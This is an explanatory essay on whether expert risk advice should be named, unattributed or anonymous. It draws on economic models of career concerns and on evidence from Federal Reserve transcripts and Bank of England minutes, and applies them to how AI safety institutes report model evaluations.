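# Named and anonymous expert advice, and what it means for AI safety institutes

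## What can be named in expert advice, and why it could change what experts say

Expert advice on risk can reach the public with or without a record of who holds which judgment. In named advice, the public can tell who holds which view, as when an economist publishes a forecast under her own name. Unattributed advice comes from a body whose members the public knows, but outsiders don't learn who took which side; many scientific committees work this way. Anonymous advice comes from people whose identities the audience does not know, such as the referees for most academic journals. An institutional report is issued in an organisation's name, and no individual answers for its judgments. Central banks, medical bodies, audit firms and climate scientists have all had to choose among these forms, and economists have developed theories of how the choice affects the advice.

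AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, now face the same choice. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and judging its risks from the results. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's staff test whether a model could help people hack or make chemical or biological weapons, how it affects people's beliefs, whether it can act in ways that limit human oversight, and whether its developer's safeguards have weak points. They test some models before companies release them, and they publish results, descriptions of their methods, and their testing software.

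It matters who is behind these publications because test scores do not settle how risky a model is. Domain experts write the marking schemes for the automated tests, and AISI warns against making strong claims from such tests alone. The institute's red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness, usually try each scenario only once. Its staff do not claim to have found the limit of what a model can do, and they think the science is too young to certify any system as safe. Ministers and companies therefore receive particular people's interpretation of incomplete evidence. Naming those people lets readers check their track records and past employers instead of having to trust the institution, but it also lets readers hold the interpretation against them later.

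### What can be named, when and to whom

An advisory body could disclose several things. A membership list shows who its members are. A register of interests shows whether members have taken money from the companies under test, and it can be published without names. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel that publishes only how many of its members lean each way. Authorship ties a person to a text, though a co-author may disagree with any given sentence in it. A vote ties a person to a conclusion. Reasons can be published with or without the name of the member who gave them ("one member thought the test too easy"). A verbatim transcript discloses the most, since it ties people even to half-formed ideas that they dropped ten minutes later. A panel can combine these in any way. For example, it might list its members and publish a vote of five to two without ever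 revealing who the two were.

When to disclose advice is a separate decision from what to disclose. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) cites a survey of more than thirty countries with open-government codes, all of which allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, releases working papers and internal recommendations only after the authorities have carried out the decision. A delay of some years differs from permanent secrecy because younger advisers expect to be looking for work when the file opens, though those near retirement may not.

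An expert can be anonymous to one audience and named to another, so "anonymous" means little unless we specify to whom. A journal referee is anonymous to the author but known to the editor. An evaluator whose name is left out of a public report is still known to her director, and perhaps to the company whose model she tested. The public can't judge her individually, but her employer still can.

### Content, conservatism and candour

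Arguments about naming often treat three outcomes as one, though each can change without the others. Suppose five evaluators estimate the chance that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and their figures are 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their joint report puts the chance at "about 10%". The content of the advice, meaning its findings, evidence and conclusions, fairly represents the middle view.

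The evaluator who believed 60% put her name to 10%. This is conservatism, which means keeping a stated judgment close to what is established or agreed, and away from one's own best estimate. Conservatism can overstate danger as well as understate it. If she had believed 0.1%, endorsing 10% would have been just as conservative. Candour is how closely what an expert says matches what the expert believes, including doubts and dissent. This report has little candour, because no reader could guess that one of the five evaluators saw a grave threat.

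If the panel now publishes the five figures without names, the middle estimate stays the same and candour recovers. If it publishes them with names, the expert who would have said 60% may say 25%, while the analysis behind every figure gets longer and better sourced, so content improves but candour falls.

Committees have their own motives for leaving out dissent. In a paper excerpted in *Masking Expert Disagreement* on Overcoming Bias, the philosopher John Beatty asks why expert committees "jointly accept" a position and withhold how much they disagree. One possible reason is paternalistic, that the public is better off hearing one voice, just as children are supposed to be better off when their parents agree. Another is that experts who disagree openly risk their standing as experts.

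### Career concerns and the discipline effect

Most of the theory about names starts from career concerns, an expert's interest in how a statement will affect later judgments of their ability. The economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard account. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) applies it to the committee that sets US interest rates, whose debates became public. The discipline effect is the extra preparation and care that experts take when others can trace a contribution to them, because good work then does more for their reputation.

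In Holmström's model, the agent works until the marginal cost of effort equals the sum of βˢ × h / (k + s × h) over future periods s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here β is the weight the agent gives the next period relative to the present one, h is the precision with which outsiders observe the agent's output, and k is the precision of what they already know about the agent's ability. Attaching a name raises h. For a newcomer with k = 1, raising h from 1 to 3 increases the first term of the sum, leaving β aside, from 0.50 to 0.75. For a veteran with k = 9, the same change increases it only from 0.10 to 0.25. Names should therefore change the behaviour of junior experts most, and Hansen and colleagues use that prediction to separate career concerns from everything else that changes over time.

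Career concerns also distort expert advice. When others can trace their contributions, experts tend to agree with the group or its leader, which is known as the conformity effect. The usual explanation is that experts look foolish if they are wrong alone but not if others make the same mistake. But experts who advise alone, rather than in a group, face similar pressure.

### Shading a report to look able

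Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who privately receives some evidence about the state of the world and sends a report to an audience. The report takes no money or effort to make. When the truth is later known, the audience compares it with the report and revises its opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion and does not know how able he or she is.

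Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, outside special cases, full honesty cannot last when an expert wants to look accurate. If the audience takes reports at face value, some reports will on average earn a better reputation than others, and the expert will want to send one of those whatever the evidence was. In their main examples, the expert is drawn toward what everybody expected beforehand, because people tend to read an extreme report as the product of bad evidence. An expert can stay honest in the special cases, for instance when nobody had any prior expectation to shade toward.

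In a simplified example, an evaluator tests an AI model that everyone initially gives a 20% chance of being dangerous. Half of all evaluators are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time. The rest are weaker and do so 60% of the time. Evaluators don't know which kind they are, so each expects to be right 75% of the time.

Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and the evaluator would get a danger signal on 15 of them. The other 80 would be harmless, but the evaluator would get a danger signal on 20 of those. So 15 of the 35 models that produce a danger signal would be dangerous, and after a danger signal the evaluator should put the risk at 43%.

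Suppose the evaluator reports under their own name and observers assume the report is sincere. Observers initially think there is an even chance that the evaluator is able. That chance rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6 if the report proves right and falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.2 if it proves wrong. If the evaluator has seen a danger signal, a report of "safe" will still prove right 57% of the time, which gives an expected reputation of 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.43. A report of "dangerous" gives 0.43 × 0.6 + 0.57 × 0.2 = 0.37, so a named evaluator who wants the higher expected reputation hides the warning.

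Asking for a probability instead of a verdict does not solve this problem. An evaluator who writes "43%" reveals the danger signal just as clearly as one who writes "dangerous". Evaluators protect their reputations by writing 8%, the probability of danger after a safe signal, since five of the 65 models that pass the tests are dangerous.

The general condition for honest reporting in Ottaviani and Sørensen is that the prior probability lies between (1 − Et)/2 and (1 + Et)/2, where Et is average skill on a scale from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1 (never wrong). Accuracy of 75% corresponds to Et = 0.5, so experts can report honestly only for priors between 25% and 75%. The prior probability of danger has to be higher than the probability that the expert is wrong. A prior of 20% is too low, and the only equilibrium left is one in which the report carries no information. A reader who understands the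 evaluator's position ignores the report and keeps an estimate of 20%, and the 15 dangerous models that the tests caught go unreported. With a prior of 1%, honest reporting requires experts who are wrong less than 1% of the time.

A companion article, *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), allows evidence to vary in strength. In its model, an expert can at best convey which way the evidence points, not how strongly. When experts speak in turn and hear those before them, opinion soon becomes so lopsided that later speakers add no information. The panel settles on a belief that more honest talk could have improved.

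All this assumes that experts don't know their own ability. If they do, they may be tempted to overstate a risk rather than keep quiet about it. In the example, an able evaluator with a danger signal would put the risk at 69%, and a weaker one at 27%. If each simply reports the state they think more likely, only able evaluators ever raise the alarm. Raising it then makes an evaluator look able whether or not the danger is real, so weaker evaluators have an incentive to do the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive a similar incentive for numerical forecasts. Able forecasters give more weight to their own evidence, so their forecasts fall further from the consensus. Distance from the consensus therefore looks like skill, and forecasters exaggerate to stand out. An institute that names its experts could get overstatement from confident veterans and silence from newcomers.

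Most evidence on how far real people behave like this comes from particular professions, but *Looking into Crystal Balls* tested the theory directly in a laboratory. Participants sent reports to an evaluator, who later learned the truth and rated how well informed the participants were. Misreporting was pervasive even in conditions where the theory allows an honest equilibrium. The theory may therefore overstate the range of conditions in which people report honestly, at least for laboratory subjects.

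### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

Prat considers what happens when a principal, the person who relies on the expert, sees the expert's action, the result, or both. He finds that seeing the result helps, but seeing the action can hurt.

In his example, half of all experts are good, and the two possible states of the world are equally likely. A weak expert's evidence is a coin toss. A good expert always recognises one of the states and does no better than a coin toss in the other. Suppose the recognisable state is danger and the other is safety. Suppose also that the principal sees both the advice and the outcome, and believes the advice sincere. An expert who reports danger then has a two-thirds chance of being good if danger was real and an even chance if it was not. An expert who reports safety has an even chance of being good if right and no chance if wrong. Reporting danger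 is never the worse choice, so every expert does it whatever the evidence, and the principal does no better than by guessing. If the principal instead sees only whether the decision turned out well, an expert is more likely to be judged good after a success than after a failure, so experts follow the evidence and the decision is right five times in eight.

The bias here is toward alarm, while in the 20% example it was toward reassurance. Prat's explanation covers both cases. One reading of the evidence is usually a better sign of the expert's ability than the other, and experts drift toward it. At a 20% prior that reading is "safe", because an able evaluator reaches it 74% of the time and a weaker one 56%.

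"Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes. An expert who repeats the clever-sounding answer risks being proved wrong only if people eventually see the consequences. The less likely that is, the stronger the case for keeping individual advice confidential. Many judgments about AI are hard to check or can only be checked late. Nobody can check a warning about a model that the company then changed, and it may take years to learn whether an expert was right about a rare catastrophe. Prat's rule for such cases is to withhold the advice until people can see the results, which is roughly what Swedish law does.

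Prat also finds that before the expert speaks, the principal gains by promising not to look, but once the expert has spoken honestly, the principal gains by looking. That gain is largest in the cases where the promise mattered most. A promise of anonymity that the institution can later revoke is therefore worth little to the person relying on it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the 1974 Nixon case, which Prat quotes, when it said that people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances".

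### Votes and united fronts

Theoretical results for committees are mixed. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, studies members who care about their individual reputations. When votes are secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision, and members conform to whatever bias the voting procedure already has. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often than they otherwise would, which makes a cautious rule even more cautious. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms. Levy adds, however, that a secret ballot combined with the right voting rule may produce better decisions than an open one.

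*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), a working paper that became a 2007 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, points the other way. In its model, competent members see the truth and the rest see noise. Two competent members therefore always agree, so disagreement is evidence that somebody is incompetent. If each of two members has an even chance of being competent, an outsider should raise that chance to 0.6 for each after seeing them agree, and cut it to one third after seeing them differ. Both the winner and the loser of an argument therefore want to hide their disagreement. They "close ranks in public", in the words of a former Federal Reserve governor whom the paper quotes.

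Wanting to look united can also distort the decision. Suppose that outsiders learn only the outcome, and that the committee goes ahead with a project only if both members favour it. Going ahead leaves each member with a reputation of 0.6 because it shows that they agreed, while holding back leaves them with 0.45 because they may have agreed or split. Members who care enough about their reputation will push to go ahead, even against the evidence. On a panel that declares a model dangerous only by unanimous vote, members would look better if they made the declaration.

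The two accounts differ mainly in whether experts know their own ability. As Hansen and colleagues read the literature, greater openness strengthens the existing effects of career concerns. Experts unsure of their ability conform more when others can watch them, while experts who know their ability, as in Levy's model, take more contrarian positions. Committee members can also talk before they vote. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that if the public insists on open meetings, members will hold the real discussion in private beforehand and then make a show of agreement in the official meeting. Outsiders would see more but be no better able to hold individuals to account.

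Even when a committee meets in private, its members can still feel pressure from each other. Visser and Swank give the example of President Kennedy's advisers on the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. No outside audience was present at the White House meetings, but the historian Arthur Schlesinger kept his objections to himself because he feared that others would find them presumptuous coming from a college professor.

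### How blame turns the bias

The 20% example assumes that a missed danger and a false alarm harm the evaluator equally, which is seldom true in practice. Suppose that an evaluator who calls a dangerous model safe is left with a reputation of 0, where an ordinary mistake leaves 0.2. After a danger signal, reporting "safe" now gives an expected reputation of only 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.34, while reporting "dangerous" still gives 0.37, so the evaluator gives the warning. Reputation cannot fall below 0, but a negative value can represent other harm to a career, such as dismissal, a public inquiry or a lawsuit. Once the value of a missed danger falls below about −4.2, even an evaluator whose tests came back clean reports "dangerous".

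| What a missed danger leaves the evaluator | Report after a danger signal | Report after a safe signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as for any mistake | "safe" (0.43 against 0.37) | "safe" (0.57 against 0.23) |
| 0 | "dangerous" (0.37 against 0.34) | "safe" (0.55 against 0.23) |
| −5 | "dangerous" (0.37 against −1.80) | "dangerous" (0.23 against 0.17) |

The report is informative only in the middle row, because readers learn nothing from a warning or a reassurance that every evaluator gives regardless of the evidence.

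The table compares the odds that the model is harmless with how much more a missed danger harms the evaluator than a false alarm does. After a danger signal the odds are four to three, so the evaluator warns if a missed danger is more than 1.33 times as harmful to them as a false alarm. After a safe signal the odds are twelve to one, so the evaluator honestly reports "safe" unless a missed danger is more than twelve times as harmful. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on which mistake brings more blame. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to see its next model may suffer more from a false alarm than from a miss, and will lean toward "safe". A named official who expects an inquiry after any disaster will lean toward "dangerous". Anonymity weakens both pressures, but it also weakens the discipline effect.

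Blame also requires a visible mistake. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, study an adviser who either recommends a risky project or declines to. If the project goes ahead and fails, the failure can be traced to the adviser. If the adviser declines, nobody learns what the project would have been worth. The adviser shares the organisation's goals and is not particularly risk-averse, but still turns down projects that the organisation would want. An AI evaluator whose "no" stops a release is in the same position, because no later event can show that the "no" was wrong.

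Lukyanov and colleagues propose protecting the adviser after a failure, and they show that this costs less than a bonus for success. Suppose that an organisation wants advisers to recommend a project whenever they are at least 60% confident, that the advisers who do so are 80% confident on average, and that an adviser right at the margin needs an extra incentive worth 0.2. A success bonus must then be worth 0.33 and costs 0.27 per recommendation, most of it going to confident advisers who would have spoken anyway. Protection after failure must be worth 0.5 but costs only 0.1 per recommendation, because it goes mainly to the doubtful cases. The protection can be money, a guarantee of continued employment, or a rule that judges a recommendation by the evidence available when the adviser made it. Lukyanov and colleagues also find that confidential internal review protects such an adviser better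 than review that outsiders can see, but they limit this to cases where career worries are holding back risks worth taking, and they do not offer it as a general defence of secrecy.

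## The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England: policymakers' views on the record

Much of the field evidence on whether experts speak differently on the record comes from central banks, especially from one episode in the United States. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. The US president appoints seven of its 19 members, the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom those banks' own boards appoint. The committee meets about eight times a year. All 19 members join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time, and the chair's proposal usually passes with few or no dissents.

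### How members learned about the transcripts

From the mid-1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee to help them write the minutes. Before reusing the tapes, they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy in the archives, but members believed that the staff simply erased the tapes. In 1993 the congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, forced the committee to discuss how it might be more open. Most members learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October, as they prepared for a congressional hearing.

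Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, opposed publishing any verbatim record. He told Congress that members tried out ideas on one another and dropped many of them, and that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under growing pressure, the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995, though according to Hansen and colleagues, members had assumed this since November 1993.

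Researchers can rarely compare what experts say in secret with what they say on the record, because secret discussions usually go unrecorded. Here they have records of both. The members did not choose or expect the change (though four had learned of the transcripts earlier that year), so a sudden shift in how they talked after November 1993 could plausibly be a result of it. Members' votes were already public, so the new rule exposed only their arguments. The five-year delay also narrows the possible explanations, because traders can't act on remarks they haven't yet read, while members may still care how colleagues, politicians and future employers will judge them.

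Other things changed at about the same time, which complicates the research. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The economy had recovered from a recession. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates that may have made debate more technical at every central bank. The Fed's staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed some short interruptions.

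### Fewer dissents

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Her data contain 1,205 such preferences. Members objected aloud much more often than they voted against him.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) used this record in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew the public would read the transcripts. Their working paper of the same name (2004) reported the same for the "bias", the committee's signal about which way it expected rates to move next.

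Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted voting members' dissents in Meade's data for 32 meetings before 1993 and 32 after it. They left out 1993 because it is hard to tell when each member knew.

| Dissents from the chairman | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced in discussion, governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Voiced in discussion, regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
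| Cast as formal votes, governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Cast as formal votes, regional presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Before 1993, members voiced dissent on 15% of the occasions when they could have, and on 8% afterwards. The drop was concentrated among the Washington governors.

The political scientists Gardner and Woolley doubt that these data settle the matter. Disagreement with Greenspan was already low and the drop was small, new members were more moderate than the people they replaced, and Greenspan may have sought more agreement. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) answers part of this criticism with a longer run of data, covering 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts a disagreement whenever a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage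 point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Their rate of disagreement then fell by about ten percentage points, and that of the regional presidents by about four, after allowing for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds.

### Separating discipline from conformity

Fewer dissents could mean that members were hiding their doubts, but counting dissents can't show whether they also prepared better. Hansen and colleagues looked for both effects in the transcripts.

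They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without a researcher choosing the words first. It produced 40 groups, many of them recognisable as subjects such as inflation, trade or commodity prices. They could then describe a member's remarks at any meeting as a mixture of subjects and measure how far that mixture differed from the committee's average. They also identified which subjects came up when a member was about to object to Greenspan's proposal, and used this to estimate how likely each member was to be dissenting.

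On average, members' contributions to the policy debate became longer and more scripted after 1993. They used 30% more words and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues do not base their conclusions on these averages, because a change in the economy or in the fashion for technical language could have caused them.

Instead they compared newcomers with veterans, because career concerns should affect newcomers more. As a measure of experience they took the number of years a person had worked in the Federal Reserve system. They restricted the main analysis to the 19 members who were serving in October 1993, so that new arrivals could not drive the result, and estimated this equation for the years 1989 to 1997:

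y = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + η × experience + φ × experience (after November 1993 only)

Here y is a feature of a member's remarks, such as how many numbers they contain. The member's usual level removes lasting personal habits, and the meeting's usual level removes anything that affected everyone present, such as a recession. The η term accounts for the ordinary effects of growing more experienced, and φ measures how much the gap between newcomers and veterans shifted. For numbers cited in discussing the economy, φ was −0.21 per year of experience. The count for a newcomer therefore rose by about 4.2 more per meeting than the count for a colleague with 20 more years in the system. The average before the change was 8.3.

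Hansen and colleagues distinguished discipline from conformity using the two main discussions in each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy. They have prepared for weeks and the chairman says little, so extra effort should appear here. In the second, the chairman states the policy he wants and the others respond, so they can conform to his view.

| Change among newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience | Discussing the economy | Discussing policy |
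|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | no clear change |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | not estimated | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and covered more subjects when they discussed the economy, which looks like discipline. But in policy discussions they spoke less often, covered fewer subjects and objected less, which looks like conformity.

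The two effects work in opposite directions, so Hansen and colleagues compared them by measuring influence. Their method resembles the way search engines rank web pages: a member scores highly if other members later talk about the subjects he or she raised, and more highly still if those members are influential. After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. If conformity had made newcomers' remarks less informative, other members should have paid them less attention, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

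That inference is weaker than the evidence for the two separate effects. Conformity could also raise the influence score, because a newcomer who sticks to Greenspan's favourite subjects will resemble him at the next meeting without having influenced him. This doubt applies less to influence within a single meeting, because Hansen and colleagues measured that from what newcomers said about the economy, where they had become less like their colleagues. On that measure, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7%, but only one of three versions found a gain in their influence on Greenspan, and the evidence for it was weak.

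Hansen and colleagues also ran a placebo test, using October 1990 as a false date for the change. Almost none of their results appeared, as they had hoped. However, newcomers' use of numbers in discussing the economy rose by 47.5% relative to veterans' at the false date, nearly the same as at the real one. Chance is a reasonable explanation, since the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero and newcomers' time on data topics moved the other way. But the use of numbers is one of the main signs of discipline, and newcomers may already have been growing more quantitative. The conformity result is also open to doubt, because Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade's simple record of who dissented instead of their own estimates.

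### Whether members still reasoned with each other

Gardner and Woolley studied every transcript from 1978 to 2007. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases people use to give or assess reasons, and counted the sentences that contained at least one. The share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, so members appeared to reason more once they were on the record.

But the rise had started years before, almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987. Once Gardner and Woolley controlled for who was chairman, economic conditions and how much members disagreed, publication had no significant effect on reasoning. Members used fewer informal contractions such as "don't" straight after the change, but the effect soon faded. Gardner and Woolley conclude that the five-year delay was enough to protect the committee's deliberations.

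Their measure is good at detecting whether members gave reasons but less good at detecting whether they listened. A member who read out a prepared speech full of "because" and "therefore" would score well even if nobody replied. Gardner and Woolley also found no change in how often the speaker changed, which comes closer to testing whether members responded to each other. Hansen and colleagues found fewer statements and questions, but they studied a shorter period and looked at the policy discussion separately.

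### Debate before the meeting

Swank and colleagues suspected that part of the FOMC's real debate had moved to private meetings before the official ones, as their theory of committees predicts. Their model has three experts (two governors and one regional president) who care about policy but also want to hide disagreement from the public.

When all three can attend the earlier meeting, publication achieves nothing. The outcome can be worse when only the governors attend. If a change in rates is right when at least two of the three experts have evidence for it, and the governors' evidence conflicts, the president's evidence should decide. But if the governors have already agreed to support the existing rate in public, the committee will keep it even when the president's evidence favours a change. Publication does have one benefit in the model, because it lets outsiders see how the governors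 as a group differ from the president.

Greenspan had predicted something similar when he argued against publication. He expected members to talk one-on-one before meetings and then announce positions they had already agreed. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan later told them at a board meeting the day before, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer recalled that the governors' discussion there was "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting.

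This fits the pattern of dissents, which fell much more among governors than among presidents. Swank and colleagues also checked whether policy had become easier to agree on, and it seems that it had not. The committee changed its main interest rate ten times from 1994 to 1997, compared with five times from 1989 to 1992. Seven of the later changes were increases, some of which the Clinton administration disliked.

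The evidence cannot establish that publication caused the private meetings. Meyer joined three years after the change, so he could not compare the two periods, and Greenspan may always have visited the governors. Hansen and colleagues think informal meetings matter less at the Fed than elsewhere, because the committee closely follows a federal law that requires public bodies to do their business in formal meetings. When they left out all the governors except the chairman, their results grew stronger. Private discussions in Washington therefore don't explain the change among newcomers, though they could still explain why the governors stopped objecting.

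### Estimating how much members care about reputation

None of these studies measures whether members gave better advice. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to, by fitting a model of how a member decides what to recommend. In their model a member favours a higher interest rate when

P(boom | evidence) ≥ π + Δ × G

The left side is how likely the member thinks it is that the economy is overheating. The threshold π reflects the member's own preferences, and is higher for members more reluctant to raise rates. G is how much better the member expects to look after recommending a low rate instead of a high one, and Δ is how much the member cares about looking good. Suppose a member has a π of 0.50 and thinks overheating is 55% likely. If she cared only about policy, she would recommend the high rate. If Δ is 10 and G is 0.01, her effective threshold rises to 0.60 and she recommends the low rate.

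Observers of a single period could not tell whether she preferred low rates or thought recommending them would make her look clever. Comparing the two regimes can separate these motives. When deliberations are secret, her recommendation can affect her reputation only if it changes the committee's decision, which happens only when the others are evenly split. G is therefore small, and her behaviour mostly reflects her preferences. When the transcripts are public, outsiders judge her own recommendation. If her preferences stay the same, the shift in her behaviour indicates how much she cares about reputation.

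Governors cared more about their reputations than regional presidents did, and newcomers cared more than veterans, as Hansen and colleagues had assumed. While the debates were secret, career concerns made little difference to the accuracy of recommendations. Once the debates were public, career concerns made recommendations less accurate in booms and more accurate in recessions. When booms and recessions are weighted by how likely each was, recommendations were more accurate with publication than with secrecy throughout the period.

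Iaryczower and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call mimicking. Members who strongly favored high or low rates moderated their positions to resemble an unbiased expert. The study also separates agreement meant to protect members' reputations from agreement that arises because they see the same economy. Reputational agreement was close to zero while debates were secret. After publication it rose among governors but fell among regional presidents, who began to respond more strongly to unemployment in their own regions, perhaps partly because they were speaking to readers there. In the researchers' simulation, a typical president disagreed with the chair 29% of the time when regional unemployment was three percentage points below the national rate, and almost never when it was more than three points above. Presidents usually want higher rates than the chair, so high regional unemployment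 brought them closer to the chair's view.

The estimate of accuracy depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Nobody observed whether a given month called for higher or lower rates, so Iaryczower and colleagues inferred it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. They also assumed that some members are experts who always know the right answer, which nearly guarantees that imitating an expert helps. Their model leaves out any extra effort that members make because they expect an audience, so the improvement they find is separate from the discipline effect. It also counts mistakes in booms and recessions as equally bad, but someone who feared inflation more than recession would have reason to prefer the secret regime.

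### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly about what to count. If a newcomer stops objecting to Greenspan but arrives with better figures, Meade and Stasavage would count the change as a loss, and Hansen and colleagues as a possible gain. Gardner and Woolley's measure wouldn't change if her speech gave as many reasons as before. If she objected in a private office the day before the meeting, the transcripts wouldn't include it.

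The studies also use different comparisons, each of which can miss something. Comparing the years before and after 1993 risks attributing the effects of other changes to the transcripts. Comparing newcomers with veterans avoids this problem but removes any effect that publication had on everyone equally. If the new rule had silenced all 19 members to the same degree, Hansen and colleagues' equation would have shown no effect. Gardner and Woolley are right that the chair matters a great deal, but Greenspan was chairman both before and after 1993, so his arrival can't explain why dissent fell between 1989 and 1997, although his growing reputation might.

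All five teams studied the same committee, the same event and largely the same transcripts, so their results do not independently confirm one another. The fall in voiced dissent is the best-supported finding, because it appears in two sets of coded recommendations and in analyses of the text. Members probably also prepared more, but fewer measures support this. Conclusions about whether monetary policy improved depend mostly on assumptions, and Hansen and colleagues say their own results do not show that it did.

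### Nine named paragraphs in London

Hansen and colleagues thought central banks should publish members' prepared remarks but keep their unscripted discussion private, citing the Bank of England as an example. When they wrote, its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second day members read out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but none of the first.

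The Bank of England's minutes have long disclosed how each member voted. Since November 2025 they have also included a signed paragraph prepared by each member, published on the day the Bank announces its decision. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented the change as part of the Bank's response to a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The Bank had come under heavy criticism for its forecasts and communication after UK inflation passed 10% in 2022.

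At the first meeting under the new format, the committee voted 5 to 4 to keep its interest rate at 4%, with the minority preferring 3.75%, according to the minutes, the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025). Most economists polled by Reuters had expected a 6 to 3 vote. In its joint summary, the committee described the risks of inflation staying too high and of it falling too low as "now more balanced" and said it needed more evidence on both. Someone who read only that summary might have thought the members were all moderately uncertain.

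In their own paragraphs, four of the five members who carried the vote sounded one-sided, stressing the risk of high inflation. Megan Greene saw higher inflation as the main risk. Catherine Mann treated the Bank's scenario of persistent inflation as her central expectation. Clare Lombardelli and Huw Pill both feared that changes in how firms and workers set prices and wages would keep inflation high. On the other side, Swati Dhingra thought the Bank should already have cut its rate, and Alan Taylor openly disagreed with the Bank's central projection and expected a weaker economy.

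Andrew Bailey, the Governor, was the fifth member of the majority, voting to hold with Greene, Mann, Lombardelli and Pill. But he found the arguments for persistent inflation less convincing than those for weak demand, and he expected further cuts. He wanted only to see whether one month of good inflation data would last. His reasons were closer to those of the four who had lost. The old format of a joint discussion and a list of votes could have shown his vote, but it would have revealed much less about how close he was to changing his mind.

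The joint part of the new minutes does mention his position separately, so a committee can convey some of this without individual statements. Conveying how members interpreted the same evidence would be harder. The Bank's staff had analysed whether households' high inflation expectations would feed into wages and prices. Mann cited this analysis as a reason to worry, while Dave Ramsden wrote that it persuaded him the effect on wages would be modest. Members also split over why households were saving so much. Mann thought people were rebuilding wealth that inflation had eroded, so the Bank should hold firm against inflation. Sarah Breeden thought households might have changed their habits for good, which would weaken demand and justify a cut.

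Lombardelli's paragraph shows that even named members will put reputational arguments in writing, at least when the reputation is the committee's. She found the case for weaker consumption compelling but still voted to hold rates, partly because the Bank could cut later, whereas having to reverse a cut would damage its credibility. If the committee had published only a collective text, readers could not have told whether one member or all nine thought this way.

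Financial analysts used the paragraphs immediately. Four days after the decision, Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, singled out Bailey as the one member for whom it had not been clear-cut. Davis thought any of the other eight were unlikely to change sides at the next meeting without a very large surprise. On 18 December the committee cut the rate to 3.75%, again by 5 to 4, and Bailey was the only member who had changed his vote. This is a single forecast, and the published votes alone would have made Bailey an obvious person to watch. But Bailey had stated in his paragraph what he was waiting for, so analysts could compare his later decision with it.

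The new format may also have changed how the Bank treats its own forecast. According to MNI's market news report *BOE MPC Votes 5-4 To Hold Bank Rate At 4%*, the central projection is now one that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. The committee no longer has to present it as every member's view, and Taylor could reject it in print without the Bank having to withdraw it.

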